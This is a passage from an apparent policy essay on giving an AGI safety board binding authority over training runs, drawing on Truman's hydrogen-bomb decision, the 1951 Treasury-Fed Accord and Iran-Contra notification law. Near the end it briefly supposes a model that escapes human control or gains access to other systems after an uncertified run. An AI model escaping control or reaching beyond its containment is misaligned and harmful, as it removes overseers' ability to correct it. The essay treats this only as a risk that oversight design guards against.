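Truman's order was narrower than Strauss's proposal. In his 1950 letter to Lilienthal, in the *Papers of Harry S Truman*, he told the Commission to determine whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible, and left the scale and pace to the Commission and the Pentagon jointly. Foster, in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, a Pentagon memorandum of 1952, recalled that Truman had also called for work on the bomb's casing and aircraft at the same time. Listeners to Truman's public announcement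 could easily have missed that he had settled a dispute. According to the Nuclear Museum, he said that, as commander in chief, he had directed the Commission to "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb.

Truman also ordered a review of national strategy, which produced the National Security Council's *NSC 68*. The paper recommending that review had raised the question of whether a programme to test feasibility would prejudge the larger decision to build the weapon. In practice it did, since Truman approved preparations for producing the bomb on 10 March 1950, before the review was finished. This bore out Smyth's view that a decision to go ahead would be hard to reverse.

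### Which arguments survived the 1951 design

The advisers and McMahon disagreed on a moral question that no later discovery in physics could settle. The advisers argued that nobody could use so large a bomb on a military target without killing a vast number of civilians, and the majority warned that it might become a weapon of genocide. McMahon answered that he could see no moral line between one large explosion and many smaller ones, and cited the wartime raids on Hamburg and Tokyo.

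They argued on strategic grounds that the country did not need the weapon. If the Soviet Union used a Super, American fission bombs could do comparable damage in return. The area a bomb destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its energy, so the committee estimated that 1,000 times the energy would destroy only about 100 times the area. McMahon thought it contradictory to call the Super both unprecedented and unnecessary, and asked why it should be singled out if it did no more than existing bombs. The two claims are compatible, because a weapon can destroy an area larger than its target. By McMahon's own figures, one Super might destroy 1,000 square miles, while Moscow covered about 120 and Leningrad 110.

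The advisers warned that only a full test could show whether a design worked, and that the bomb would need tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen made in reactors that could otherwise make plutonium for fission bombs. They still gave an "imaginative and concerted attack" on the problem a better than even chance of success within five years. Herbert York (1975), in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, considers this about as favourable an estimate as anyone could honestly have given, and rejects the charge that Oppenheimer exaggerated the difficulties. Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) supports York. In August 1950, six months after Truman's order, the laboratory's scientists still could not say whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible or worth the money.

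Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design in which a small fission explosion could ignite a fusion explosion of any size. It removed most of the technical objection and the part of the strategic objection that depended on cost. The moral objection remained, as did the part of the strategic objection that depended on the number of Soviet cities. Oppenheimer nevertheless dropped his opposition, largely because he now thought a Soviet hydrogen bomb was inevitable, according to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*. He later called the design "technically sweet". Hans Bethe, who had refused to work on the Super, returned to help build it.

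The objection closest to a modern safety case failed sooner. In October the committee's majority feared that fallout from a few Supers could harm the whole world, and on 9 November the commissioners suggested that perhaps ten might pollute the atmosphere dangerously. On 25 November Strauss told Truman that, according to new studies, it would take many hundreds. A safety board risks the same failure if it combines warnings about what a system might do with doubts about whether it will work, because critics will treat the warnings as discredited too if the system works. In its refusal, the example board should state the danger and the evidence for it separately from any doubts about feasibility, so that later engineering success does not appear to answer the warning.

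### What advisers lack

The eight scientists were advisers, so the work could begin even if they failed to persuade others to oppose it. Under a certification gate, Truman would have needed their consent. They had no right to present their case to him, and none of them sat on the group that made the final recommendation. Their views reached that group through Lilienthal, who was outnumbered and about to leave.

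The General Advisory Committee could not appeal to the public either. A senator revealed on television in November 1949 that the government was considering a superbomb, but the committee's report remained secret until 1974. The committee had asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement of policy, and Lilienthal, Pike and Smyth had wanted Truman to explain publicly if he decided against the bomb. The Joint Chiefs wanted the whole subject kept secret. Truman announced his decision and then restricted further official information, so the public learned of the decision without hearing the best argument against it.

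The advice still had some effect. It probably helped win over three of the five commissioners, and it contributed to a three-month review and an initial order limited to feasibility. Officials rejected the October report's recommendation against developing the hydrogen bomb, but they readily accepted much of the rest, which helped them compete, and greatly increased production of bomb material.

An AGI safety board would not necessarily lose in the same way as Truman's scientific advisers. The advisers mostly objected to what the government might do with a finished bomb, and Truman could hope never to use it. A safety board might object that the training run itself could go catastrophically wrong. In that case a president could not make the country safer just by finishing first, and the board could appeal to national self-interest in a way that the scientists of 1949 mostly could not. The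 board would still have to convince the president that the danger was real, and a president who doubted it could simply ignore the board if it had no vote.

### Would a binding vote have held?

If the 1946 Act had required a majority of the Commission to approve work on any new type of nuclear weapon, and had not given the president two ways around the Commission, the three-to-two vote against the Super would have blocked it in November 1949. Truman could not lawfully have dismissed Lilienthal, Pike or Smyth for voting no, because the Supreme Court still upheld protections against such dismissals.

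He would hardly have needed to. Lilienthal left on 15 February 1950, which would have tied the vote and kept the work blocked until the Senate confirmed a fifth commissioner who supported the bomb. All five seats' terms expired on 30 June 1950 anyway, because Congress had refused to let the first commissioners move on to long staggered terms. Even if Lilienthal had stayed, the veto would have lasted five months from Truman's order.

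Congress could have ended it sooner. A subcommittee of the Joint Committee had come back from Berkeley and Los Alamos enthusiastic about an immediate programme, and McMahon could have introduced an amendment within days. Hickenlooper and other Republicans already thought the Commission was too slow with weapons. The amendment would probably have passed easily, and Truman would have signed it. In 1950 the administration asked Congress for an extra $260 million for the thermonuclear programme.

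A statutory stop authority is strongest against a president whom Congress will not support. In 1950 both branches favoured the bomb, and no board can hold out for long against both. But a binding vote would have forced the bomb's supporters to win in Congress instead of in a seven-minute meeting. Members would have had to ask why three commissioners and eight leading scientists opposed the programme. Some of the debate would have been secret, and McMahon's side would probably still have won, but Congress might have attached conditions such as Smyth's early review or a separate vote before the first full test.

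The full test was the natural place for a gate, because the advisers and the commissioners agreed that only a full test could show whether the bomb worked. A ban on "development" would have led to arguments about which calculations it covered, and even the advisers wanted research on fusion for the booster to continue. In 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military science during the war, urged the government to postpone the first test and seek an agreement with the Soviet Union to ban such tests. He too could only advise, and the test went ahead on 1 November, three days before the presidential election.

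### York's case that waiting was safe

A longer refusal would have carried the risk that worried McMahon. York examined that risk in his article and in a book, *The Advisors*, and concluded that the United States could safely have followed the October advice. He had been the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, which Teller had campaigned to create.

York starts from the actual dates. The first American hydrogen device, Mike, exploded in November 1952 with the force of 10 million tons of TNT (10 megatons). That month the United States also tested King, a pure fission bomb of half a megaton. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of a few hundred kilotons that got part of its energy from fusion. The Soviets tested a true superbomb of a few megatons in November 1955.

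York then supposes that Truman had said no, while the Soviet Union carried on and the United States kept improving its fission bombs. In both of his scenarios, the Soviet test of August 1953 alarms Washington and prompts a crash programme. Better computers and the booster test results would have helped American scientists reach a multi-megaton design between September 1955 and April 1956. In York's worst plausible case, the Soviet superbomb still arrives in November 1955 and the American one follows about five months later. He thinks this delay would have mattered little, because either country would have needed years to build a large stock and American factories had the advantage. Meanwhile, the United States would have had the King fission bomb and its large supply of ordinary atomic bombs.

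York thinks that without the Mike test, the Soviet superbomb would more likely have come in 1957 or 1958. The test showed Soviet scientists that a much larger explosion was possible, and its fallout may have given them clues to the design.

Soviet evidence weakens this second scenario. Igor Tamm's group in Moscow, which included Andrei Sakharov, was working on thermonuclear weapons by 1948, and that year Sakharov proposed the layered design behind the 1953 bomb. Soviet weapons scientists later said that they got no useful information from Mike's fallout. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. The Soviet government ordered a full programme on 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement and possibly in response to it, but the research that made the order possible was already under way.

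This undermines the advisers' hope of "providing by example some limitations on the totality of war" more than York's worst case, which already assumes that Moscow would have ignored the example. York also acknowledged that the two countries began high-priority programmes at about the same time. To overturn his conclusion, a critic would have to show that the Soviet Union could have tested a superbomb well before November 1955, or that a few months' lead would have given it a usable advantage. The Soviet evidence on the 1948 research does not establish either point.

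York's calculation has a different weakness, since it depends on dates nobody knew in January 1950. Strauss thought that a Soviet project might already be well along. McMahon reminded Truman that American and British intelligence had just misjudged the date of the first Soviet atomic bomb by three years. York counters that most American atomic scientists had predicted in 1945 that the Soviets would need four or five years, and the Soviet test came after four years and six weeks. Truman therefore had a fairly good forecast available from the scientists, but the more recent intelligence estimate had been wrong, and it had predicted the Soviet bomb too late.

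## The Federal Reserve in wartime and the 1951 Accord

Unlike the scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb, the leaders of the Federal Reserve (the Fed) had a vote, but they chose not to use it to resist the Treasury during the Second World War. From 1942 until more than five years after the war, they held interest rates where the Treasury wanted them. Early in 1951, during the Korean War, they refused to continue, and Harry Truman gave way. An AI safety board could lose its independence as the Fed did, without a dismissal or a lawsuit, but might find it much harder to regain.

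### What the Fed gave up

A government borrows by selling bonds, or Treasury bills for loans of a few months. The Fed influences interest rates by buying and selling these securities. When it buys, it pays with newly created money, which pushes rates down.

In April 1942, at the Treasury's request, the Fed committed to a rate of 3/8 of 1% on Treasury bills. It also implicitly capped the rate on long-term bonds at 2.5%, according to Romero's *The Treasury-Fed Accord*. Liberty Street Economics, a New York Fed blog, gives the rates in between, such as 7/8 of 1% for one-year debt and 2% for ten-year debt. The Chicago Fed notes that these rates were slightly above those of November 1941, so the promise probably looked easy to keep. But the government's debt rose from $58 billion at the end of 1941 to $276 billion four years later.

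Suppose an insurance company owns a Treasury bond that pays $25 a year and will repay $1,000 in 20 years. Investors start to worry about inflation and want a return of 3%. On an open market the bond's price would fall to about $926. Under the cap, the sale goes differently:

1. The company offers the bond for $1,000, and no private investor will pay that much.
2. The Fed has to buy it at $1,000, because a lower price would mean a rate above 2.5%.
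3. The Fed pays by adding $1,000 to the reserves that the company's bank holds with it, and the bank adds $1,000 to the company's account. Nobody else's account has shrunk, so the country has $1,000 more money.
4. If banks must keep reserves equal to a fifth of their deposits, they can now make new loans until total deposits have grown by as much as $5,000.

Whenever investors wanted to sell at the fixed price, the Fed had to buy, and the money supply grew whether or not Fed officials thought that wise. The fixed rates also encouraged banks to sell their short-term debt, because long-term bonds paid far more and, with the Fed guaranteeing their price, were just as easy to turn into cash. Hetzel and Leach explain in *The Fiftieth Anniversary of the Treasury-Fed Accord* that the Fed ended up holding almost all of the short-term debt as a result. Leach had worked on the Fed's staff during the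 dispute that followed.

### Suspension by consent

No law required any of this. The Banking Act of 1935 had removed the Treasury secretary from the Fed's board, given its governors long terms and kept the rule that they could be removed only for cause. It also established the present Federal Open Market Committee, in which the seven governors and five presidents of regional Federal Reserve banks decide which securities to buy and sell. *How Congress Designed the Federal Reserve to Be Independent of Presidential Control* (Richardson and Wilcox 2025) points out that the first draft of the act gave the president control of monetary policy. Congress debated the draft at length and rejected that part.

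Marriner Eccles, who chaired the Fed from 1934 to 1948, wrote the draft. He had argued that the Fed's leaders should serve at the president's discretion, according to *Federal Reserve Independence and Congressional Intent* (Richardson and Wilcox, 2024). By 1948 he was telling a House committee that the board was "an agent of the Congress" and belonged to no administration (quoted in Nelson, 2026, *The Practice of U.S. Monetary Policy Independence from Martin to Greenspan*).

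In 1942 Congress left the Fed's statutory independence intact, and Franklin Roosevelt dismissed no governor. Eccles would have preferred to pay for the war with higher taxes, along with wage and price controls. But he and his colleagues concluded that winning mattered most and that they could help most by keeping borrowing cheap. Eccles still defended that decision in 1951. The wartime deficit had reached $60 billion a year, and he thought nobody could have financed it while the Fed kept money tight.

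He may well have been right about the war, but the agreement had no end date. The cap on long-term rates stayed in place after Truman declared hostilities over on 31 December 1946. Consumer prices rose 17.6% in the year to June 1947 and 9.5% the following year, partly because wartime price controls had ended. By June 1948, $1,000 in cash could buy only what $777 had bought two years earlier.

Hetzel and Leach quote a letter of May 1947 that helps explain why the Fed kept to the arrangement. The directors of the Philadelphia Fed had asked for action against inflation. The board in Washington replied that the Treasury secretary would complain to the president, the president would go to Congress, and Congress would probably end the Fed's "freedom of action" at once. The governors feared losing their independence if they used it, and they also doubted that using it would help. The letter dismissed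 people who thought otherwise as "monetary cranks". This doubt predated the war, but it made the arrangement easier to accept.

In January 1948 Truman declined to reappoint Eccles as chairman and gave no reason. A member of Truman's staff later said Truman did it to show Eccles "who's boss". Eccles's separate term as a governor ran until 1958, so he stayed on the board and kept his vote. The new chairman was Thomas McCabe, a paper manufacturer who had chaired the Philadelphia directors when they sent their complaint.

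### The disputed meeting of January 1951

The Korean War began in June 1950. On 18 August the Federal Open Market Committee voted to raise the rate on one-year debt from 1.25% to 1.375% without the Treasury's agreement. Allan Sproul, the president of the New York Fed, said the committee should tell the Treasury what it intended to do and "not seek instructions". John Snyder, the Treasury secretary, immediately announced a large issue of new debt at the old rate, expecting to force the Fed to back down. To keep the new issue from failing, the Fed bought it at Snyder's price, but it sold its other short-term securities at lower prices, which raised the market rate. Snyder was furious but could not stop the Fed from trading.

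The committee had not yet touched the cap on long-term bonds, which mattered far more than an eighth of a percentage point. In late November, China's army drove back the American-led forces in Korea. Shoppers expected shortages and rushed to buy, and from December to February consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 21%. Truman wanted a public promise that the cap would hold as long as the fighting lasted. He wrote to McCabe that a collapse in bond prices was "exactly what Mr. Stalin wants".

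On 18 January 1951 Snyder told a business audience in New York that he had conferred with Truman and McCabe and that new government borrowing would stay within the 2.5% rate. McCabe said he had not agreed to this, and only the full committee could have. A week later Eccles told Congress that the policy made the banking system "an engine of inflation".

Truman then summoned the whole committee to the White House for 31 January, which no president had done before. McCabe told the members beforehand that they could agree to the president's demand or resign. Sproul suggested asking Congress to settle the matter. James Vardaman, a governor and an old friend of Truman's, said that at such a time board members were no longer civilian officers, and that he would do whatever the commander in chief requested. At the meeting Truman called the emergency the greatest the country had ever faced, including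 both world wars, and asked the members to protect confidence in government securities. Nobody discussed a specific rate, and the members made no commitment.

The next morning the White House announced that the Fed had "pledged its support" for keeping government securities stable as long as the emergency lasted. A Treasury spokesman added that this meant keeping prices at their present levels. An internal note from the Treasury Department (1951) shows that bond prices rose slightly the same day, though some traders wondered what "stabilization" meant. On 2 February the White House released a letter in which Truman thanked McCabe for his assurance that prices would stay where they were.

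McCabe had planned to ask Truman privately to withdraw the letter, but Eccles acted first. Without consulting anyone, he gave three newspapers a record of the meeting that another governor had written and that Sproul and the other governors had checked. The papers printed it on Sunday 4 February. Brookings' *What is the Treasury-Fed Accord of 1951, and why is it important?* recounts that the New York Times headline began "Truman Is Disputed by Reserve Board".

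Vardaman (1951), Truman's closest ally on the board, gave a rival account the next day in *Statement by Governor James K. Vardaman, Jr*. He wrote that Truman had left the room believing that the committee would support the Treasury's programme, and that it was tragic to have let him think so. He also announced that he would waive any "theoretical statutory authority" in order to support the president in the emergency. But he conceded that the published record, which contradicted the White House, was correct in its essential details.

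### How the Fed won

The committee met again from 6 to 8 February. The minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee (1951) show Eccles telling his colleagues that they were almost solely to blame for the inflation. The government was running a surplus, but the Fed had bought $3.5 billion of government securities since May, and the money supply had grown by $7 billion in six months. He saw no similarity to 1941, when the country had 10 million unemployed and many idle factories.

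McCabe asked whether the Defense Production Act, then five months old, allowed Truman to direct the committee. The Fed's general counsel thought the act's wording gave the president no such authority. Sproul argued that if the committee acted on its own authority, Congress could review its decision, but if the committee complied, Congress would probably do nothing. The members then approved a letter telling Truman that further bond buying would undermine confidence in the dollar. Only Vardaman voted against it.

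Outside support for the Fed was mixed. McCabe thought that the financial press, the main farmers' federation and a leading business group broadly agreed with the Fed. The large banks would not back it publicly, and Eccles accused them of lacking courage. Congress was divided. FRASER's *Treasury-Federal Reserve Accord of 1951* records that by early 1950 the Joint Committee on the Economic Report wanted the Treasury's debt policy to be consistent with the Fed's. But in February 1951 the committee's chairman, Senator Joseph O'Mahoney, joined two other senators in urging McCabe to withdraw the letter and wait. Representative Wright Patman had accused Eccles of "sabotaging the Treasury".

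But the Fed's powers were already law, so it would win unless Truman could find a majority in Congress to change them. The committee refused to withdraw its letter and told the Treasury that from 19 February it would no longer maintain the existing arrangement. The Treasury had old debt to refinance and might soon need to borrow more, and a public quarrel would make both harder. Snyder was in hospital for an eye operation, so his assistant secretary, William McChesney Martin, negotiated.

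Under the resulting Accord, investors could exchange their 2.5% bonds for new ones that paid 2.75% but could not be sold on the market. Holders could convert the new bonds into five-year notes, and the Fed would spend up to $200 million supporting the price of those notes during the exchange. This commitment was small compared with the old bonds, which totaled about $40 billion. The Fed spent the whole sum in three days and refused when Treasury officials asked for more.

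The separation took longer than the one-sentence public announcement of 4 March suggested. Brookings dates the practical end of the Treasury's hold on interest rates to 1953. *Fiscal Dominance and US Monetary Policy* finds that the Fed continued to adjust its policy around the Treasury's debt sales until 1975.

Truman asked McCabe to resign right after the Accord. McCabe agreed on condition that the Fed found his successor acceptable, and Truman chose Martin. Martin defended the Fed's independence as chairman until 1970, although many people on Wall Street and on the Fed's own staff had assumed that his appointment meant the Treasury had regained control of the Fed. Hetzel and Leach repeat a story, from an interview decades later, that Truman said only "traitor" to Martin when he once passed him on a New York street.

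The Fed was also lucky. Hetzel and Leach think Truman did not resume the fight because he could no longer have won in Congress. A lending scandal had damaged him, and in April he infuriated the public by dismissing General Douglas MacArthur. Inflation fell to about 3% for the rest of 1951 and below 1.5% in 1952, so it was hard to blame the Fed's new freedom for making things worse.

### Could a safety board recover in the same way?

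The Fed's legal powers survived because its leaders had only stopped using them. The example board might also stop using its powers if a president asked it to certify every run in advance until a rival's project was beaten. Members who believed in the emergency could agree without breaking any law. Even if the ruling in *Trump v. Cook* covered them, it would not help, because it limits a president's power to dismiss members, not to persuade them. The Fed itself could again agree to set its powers aside. Hetzel (2026), in *Defending Fed Independence Through Transparency, Accountability, and Rule-Based Monetary Policy*, reports that Donald Trump has called for a return to the old caps. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's new chairman, has proposed a new accord with the Treasury but has not detailed its terms.

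Congress could make this kind of surrender harder by stating that a certificate is valid only for one named run and that no promise to approve future runs binds the board. If Congress wants to allow faster reviews in a crisis, it could let the board adopt them for 30 days at a time, with four votes required for each renewal. The board should also have to write down the facts that justify the change. In 1951 Eccles could show that the conditions of 1941 no longer held, but by then the policy had continued for years after they ended.

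A board that keeps its powers also needs members willing to use them. Eccles lost the chairmanship in 1948 but stayed on the Board as an ordinary member and led the revolt three years later. A president could, however, remove a member of the example board altogether. The replacement might surprise the president, as Martin surprised Truman, but a sensible design would not depend on that.

The Treasury, the Fed's opponent, also needed its help every time it returned to the bond market, so the committee had repeated chances to refuse. By contrast, the president may not need the safety board for months after it certifies a run. This is a good reason to keep all four of Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints, since a board that gave way before training could still refuse to allow the model's use.

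A safety board would have a weaker constituency than the Federal Reserve had in 1951. Every consumer had a stake in that dispute, and farmers and business groups could follow it in the newspapers. Most of the people a safety board protects would not know that a run was under way. Its best-informed supporters would be the project's own researchers, who could lose their jobs or clearances for speaking out. Eccles released a confidential record, but a record of a secret AI programme would probably be classified, so someone who released it might also go to prison. The law should therefore let the board publish the bare fact that it has refused a certificate or suspended its reviews.

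The harm was also easy to see in 1951. The government published a consumer price index every month, and 21% inflation was hard to dismiss. AI has no comparable measure of accumulating danger. If the board approves a run under pressure and nothing goes wrong, the president will cite the result as proof that the reviews were unnecessary. Some members may agree, much as the Fed's governors had doubted their own influence over prices. Congress could require regular public counts of serious incidents and of runs certified without a complete safety case. These counts would give the board some evidence, though the worst failure might come without smaller ones before it.

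The largest difference is how much can be repaired once independence is restored. The Fed could not give savers back what they had lost to inflation, but it could stop adding to the damage, and the economy recovered. A veto restored after a training run comes too late if the run has produced a system that escapes human control. If the model is dangerous but still contained, the board could use the veto to keep it from gaining access to other systems, forbid its use in research and block the next run.

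The value of a late recovery therefore depends on which run carries the most danger. Suppose a project plans three runs, with a 1%, 3% and 9% chance of catastrophe. If all three go ahead, the total chance is about 12.6%. A board that regains its veto after the first run and blocks the other two has allowed only a 1% risk, but it would have allowed a 9% risk if the order were reversed. Nobody knows the real numbers, but if danger rises with capability, an early override does less harm than a late one, and the board should fight to recover its veto even after losing it once.

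It would have to do so before the next run finished, and the Fed's pace might be too slow for that. The open fight lasted six and a half months, from the August vote to the Accord, and the Fed's leaders had waited years before starting it.

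## Iran-Contra and the duty to notify Congress

Marriner Eccles could tell newspapers about the Federal Reserve's dispute because he had attended the meeting. But if a president had the uncertified run carried out in secret, the example board and Congress might not learn of it until it was over. To prevent this, Congress has passed laws that require presidents to report secret operations. One such law was in force when Ronald Reagan's administration sold missiles to Iran and helped to arm rebels in Nicaragua after Congress had cut off their military aid. A plane crash exposed the Nicaraguan operation, and a Lebanese magazine revealed the missile sales.

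### The rules in 1985

A covert action is an operation meant to influence events abroad without revealing that the US government is behind it. The Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974 required the president to issue a finding that each one was important to national security and to report it to Congress. *The Barr/Cheney/Bush Turning Point for CIA Notifications to the Senate* (Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi, 2019) traces how these reports went to eight committees until the Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 cut the number to two. The act required intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant operations they were still planning. The committees had no right to approve or reject an operation.

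The 1980 act had two exceptions. In extraordinary circumstances, the president could limit advance notice to eight leaders: the top Democrat and Republican in each chamber and on each intelligence committee. The act also allowed for cases in which the president told nobody in advance, but he then had to inform both committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. Earlier that year, Jimmy Carter had tried to rescue American hostages in Iran without telling Congress, and the mission had failed. The Senate passed the act by 89 votes to 1. The lone opponent, William Proxmire, thought the reporting rule had so many loopholes that it ended effective reporting.

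Reagan added a rule of his own in January 1985, when he signed a directive requiring a written finding for every covert action.

Congress had separately restricted aid to the Contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. In late 1982, the first of several amendments by Representative Edward Boland barred the CIA from spending money to overthrow that government. A year later Congress capped aid at $24 million. Support for the programme collapsed in the spring of 1984, when it became known that the CIA had secretly mined Nicaraguan harbours. The strictest Boland amendment, which Reagan signed on 12 October 1984, prohibited the CIA, the Pentagon and any other agency or entity "involved in intelligence activities" from using available funds to directly or indirectly support military operations in Nicaragua.

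### Foreign money and White House staff

Reagan told his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, to keep the Contras together "body and soul". McFarlane had already turned to Saudi Arabia, which agreed by May 1984 to give $1 million a month and later doubled the sum. At a White House meeting that June, Secretary of State George Shultz warned that asking other countries for money might be seen as an impeachable offence. According to *Iran/contra*, by the Office of Independent Counsel, which investigated the affair for more than six years under the former judge Lawrence Walsh, McFarlane told the group to approach no foreign government until the attorney general gave an opinion, and did not mention the Saudi payments.

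The Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1987) found that Reagan and his staff had secretly raised $34 million from other countries by the start of 1986. Private American donors gave another $2.7 million, and some had their pictures taken with the president.

Oliver North, a Marine officer on the National Security Council staff, took control of the money in July 1985. He ran a private organisation they called the Enterprise with Richard Secord, a retired air force general, and Secord's business partner Albert Hakim. The Enterprise had its own aircraft, pilots, airfield, ship and Swiss bank accounts. More than $47 million, including later proceeds from the Iranian arms sales, passed through those accounts, according to the Office of Independent Counsel's *Executive Summary*.

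The CIA and the Pentagon withdrew many of their people from Central America to comply with the Boland amendment, and North's network took their place. His defenders argued that he had broken no law, because the National Security Council's staff advised the president and was not an agency "involved in intelligence activities". A lawyer for the president's Intelligence Oversight Board accepted this argument in September 1985. The amendment's text gives it some basis, since it named the CIA and the Pentagon but not the White House. But the amendment also covered any other "entity" doing intelligence work, and North was directing a secret war.

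Officials who trusted the argument could have made it to Congress. Instead, McFarlane assured two House committee chairmen in the autumn of 1985 that his staff was obeying the law. In August 1986 North told 11 members of the House Intelligence Committee that he had neither raised money for the Contras nor given them military advice. The committee was satisfied, a resolution demanding documents from the president died, and McFarlane's successor, John Poindexter, sent North a message saying "Well done."

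### Missiles for Iran

In the summer of 1985, kidnappers in Lebanon were holding seven Americans. Israel proposed that missile sales to Iran might free them. Shultz and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger objected repeatedly, but Reagan went ahead:

- **August and September 1985.** With American approval, Israel sent Iran 504 American-made anti-tank missiles. Reagan had signed no finding and told nobody in Congress. The kidnappers released one hostage.
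- **November 1985.** An airline secretly owned by the CIA delivered 18 anti-aircraft missiles from Israel. McFarlane had told North to keep each order for replacing Israel's missiles under $14 million, because he believed that Congress would have to hear about anything larger.
- **5 December 1985.** CIA officials realised that their part in the November delivery had needed a finding. Reagan signed one that approved what the agency had already done and directed that Congress not be notified. Poindexter destroyed it a year later to spare Reagan embarrassment.
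- **17 January 1986.** Reagan signed a new finding for direct American sales through private intermediaries, again with no notice to Congress. He had signed an earlier version on 6 January without realising that it was a draft. Iran received 1,000 anti-tank missiles in February, and the kidnappers released nobody.

The January finding was in writing, came before the shipments it covered and had the attorney general's approval. It still did not restrain the operation, because nobody in Congress saw it. In 1986, reportedly several months after Reagan signed the finding, CIA director William Casey promised the Senate committee advance notice whenever an operation was to supply significant military equipment for the first time. Casey made this agreement, described by the Congressional Research Service (2006), while the missile sales to Iran were still secret.

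The sales also helped pay for the war in Nicaragua. The Pentagon charged $3,700 for each anti-tank missile and Iran paid $10,000, which left a profit of about $6.3 million on the February shipments alone. North sent part of these profits to the Contras. Congress did not know about the sales and had forbidden the Contra operation they helped finance.

Nicaraguan soldiers shot down one of the Enterprise's planes on 5 October 1986 and captured an American crewman, Eugene Hasenfus. Reagan and other officials denied any government connection. On 17 October Congress released $100 million in new aid for the Contras. On 3 November, 290 days after the January finding, the Lebanese magazine reported the missile sales. On 25 November Attorney General Edwin Meese announced that profits from the sales had gone to the Contras. The deals had freed three hostages, but kidnappers had taken two more Americans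 in September.

### Who was responsible

The majority on the congressional committees blamed a "cabal of the zealots" around North and Poindexter, but held Reagan ultimately responsible for tolerating it. Eight Republican members dissented. The Los Angeles Times' *GOP Minority Concedes Reagan Erred* reported that they acknowledged Reagan had made mistakes but denied that there was a constitutional crisis or general contempt for the law. They saw the majority's report as a weapon in a long struggle between Congress and the president over foreign policy.

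In the Office of Independent Counsel's *Concluding Observations*, Walsh concluded that North and his colleagues had carried out two of Reagan's policies with the knowledge and help of senior officials, rather than acting as a cabal. However, he found no credible evidence that Reagan had committed a crime.

The two accounts suggest different remedies. Requiring the president's signature would force aides acting behind his back to reveal their plans, but it adds little if the president wanted the secrecy. Walsh's account fits the missile sales better, because Reagan signed the orders not to tell Congress. Walsh's account is less certain for the diversion of profits to the Contras, because Poindexter testified that he had kept the diversion from Reagan, and aides had shredded many of the relevant records.

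The Justice Department's *The President’s Compliance with the “Timely Notification” Requirement of Section 501(b)* (1986) defended not telling Congress about the Iran operation. It argued that secret diplomacy is central to the president's power, so any vague limit on it should be read in the president's favour. It concluded that the requirement to notify Congress "in a timely fashion" gave the president "virtually unfettered discretion" to wait until disclosure could no longer endanger the operation. On this reading, a president who feared that Congress would stop an operation could always wait until it was finished.

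Walsh charged 14 people. Juries convicted four and seven pleaded guilty, but few suffered much for it:

- Appeals courts overturned the convictions of North and Poindexter. Congress had given both men immunity in return for public testimony, and the judges could not be sure that this testimony had not influenced the trial witnesses.
- The government refused to release classified information for North's trial, and Walsh had to drop the central conspiracy charge. The case against a CIA station chief collapsed for the same reason. Walsh believed that the information was already public.
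- On 24 December 1992 President George H. W. Bush pardoned six people. They included Weinberger, whose trial for lying about the affair was less than two weeks away.

The notification law had no criminal penalty, so prosecutors relied on charges such as lying to Congress, destroying records and misusing money. Only Thomas Clines, who had bought arms for the Enterprise, went to prison, and his convictions were for tax offences.

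### What the 1991 reforms fixed

The congressional committees recommended that presidents report every finding within 48 hours. The Senate approved this by 79 to 19 in March 1988, but the House never passed its own version. William Cohen, a Republican senator, then tried to bar the CIA from using its contingency reserve for any operation not reported to Congress. William Barr, then a senior Justice Department lawyer, answered that Congress could not use its control of money to force a president to give up constitutional discretion in foreign affairs. A ban on spending for uncertified training runs would face the same objection, although training a model domestically is much further from diplomacy.

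Congress passed a bill without the fixed deadline in 1990, but Bush refused to sign it. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Authorizing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1991 for the Intelligence Activities* (1991), his main objection was to a clause that treated any request to a foreign government or private citizen to conduct a covert action as a covert action in itself. He feared the clause would discourage ordinary diplomatic conversations. Congress rewrote it, and Bush signed the new bill in August 1991.

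The resulting rules, now in the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, address most of the evasions of 1985 and 1986. A finding must be in writing and cannot approve something that has already happened. It must name every agency with a significant part in the operation and state whether anyone outside the government will help or provide funding. It cannot authorise a breach of any statute. No agency may spend money on a covert action without a finding, even money that Congress did not appropriate. The president must normally report the finding to both intelligence committees before the operation starts.

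The law kept the "timely fashion" exception. Its 48-hour deadline applies only to writing down a decision that the president made orally in an emergency. Two nominees to run the CIA had told senators in 1987 that timely notice meant notice within several days, but Congress did not put that into the statute.

The president can still limit advance notice to the eight leaders. Supporters say this protects the most sensitive operations while keeping Congress involved. Critics quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* reply that the eight cannot take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss the operation with colleagues. Even if all eight object, they have no legal power to stop the operation, though they can press the president to reconsider or try to cut off later funding. Since 2010 the president has had to give written reasons for restricting notice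 and, within 180 days, either inform the full committees or justify further secrecy.

Congress also left ordinary military operations out of the definition of covert action. On 21 June 2025, American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites in Iran. Republican leaders in Congress had heard beforehand, but Mark Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, said nobody had told them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the administration had notified Congress once the planes were safely out, and had complied with the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which gives a president 48 hours to report after sending forces into hostilities. If the bombing had counted as a covert action, Warner and Himes would have been entitled to any advance notice, even one restricted to eight congressional leaders.

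### What a notice rule for the example board should require

Neither law would normally cover a training run, because building a model in the United States is not in itself a use of force or an attempt to influence events abroad. Congress would need a separate rule, which should state that reporting an uncertified run does not make it lawful. Otherwise a president's lawyers could argue that Congress, by requiring reports of overrides, had accepted that presidents may order them.

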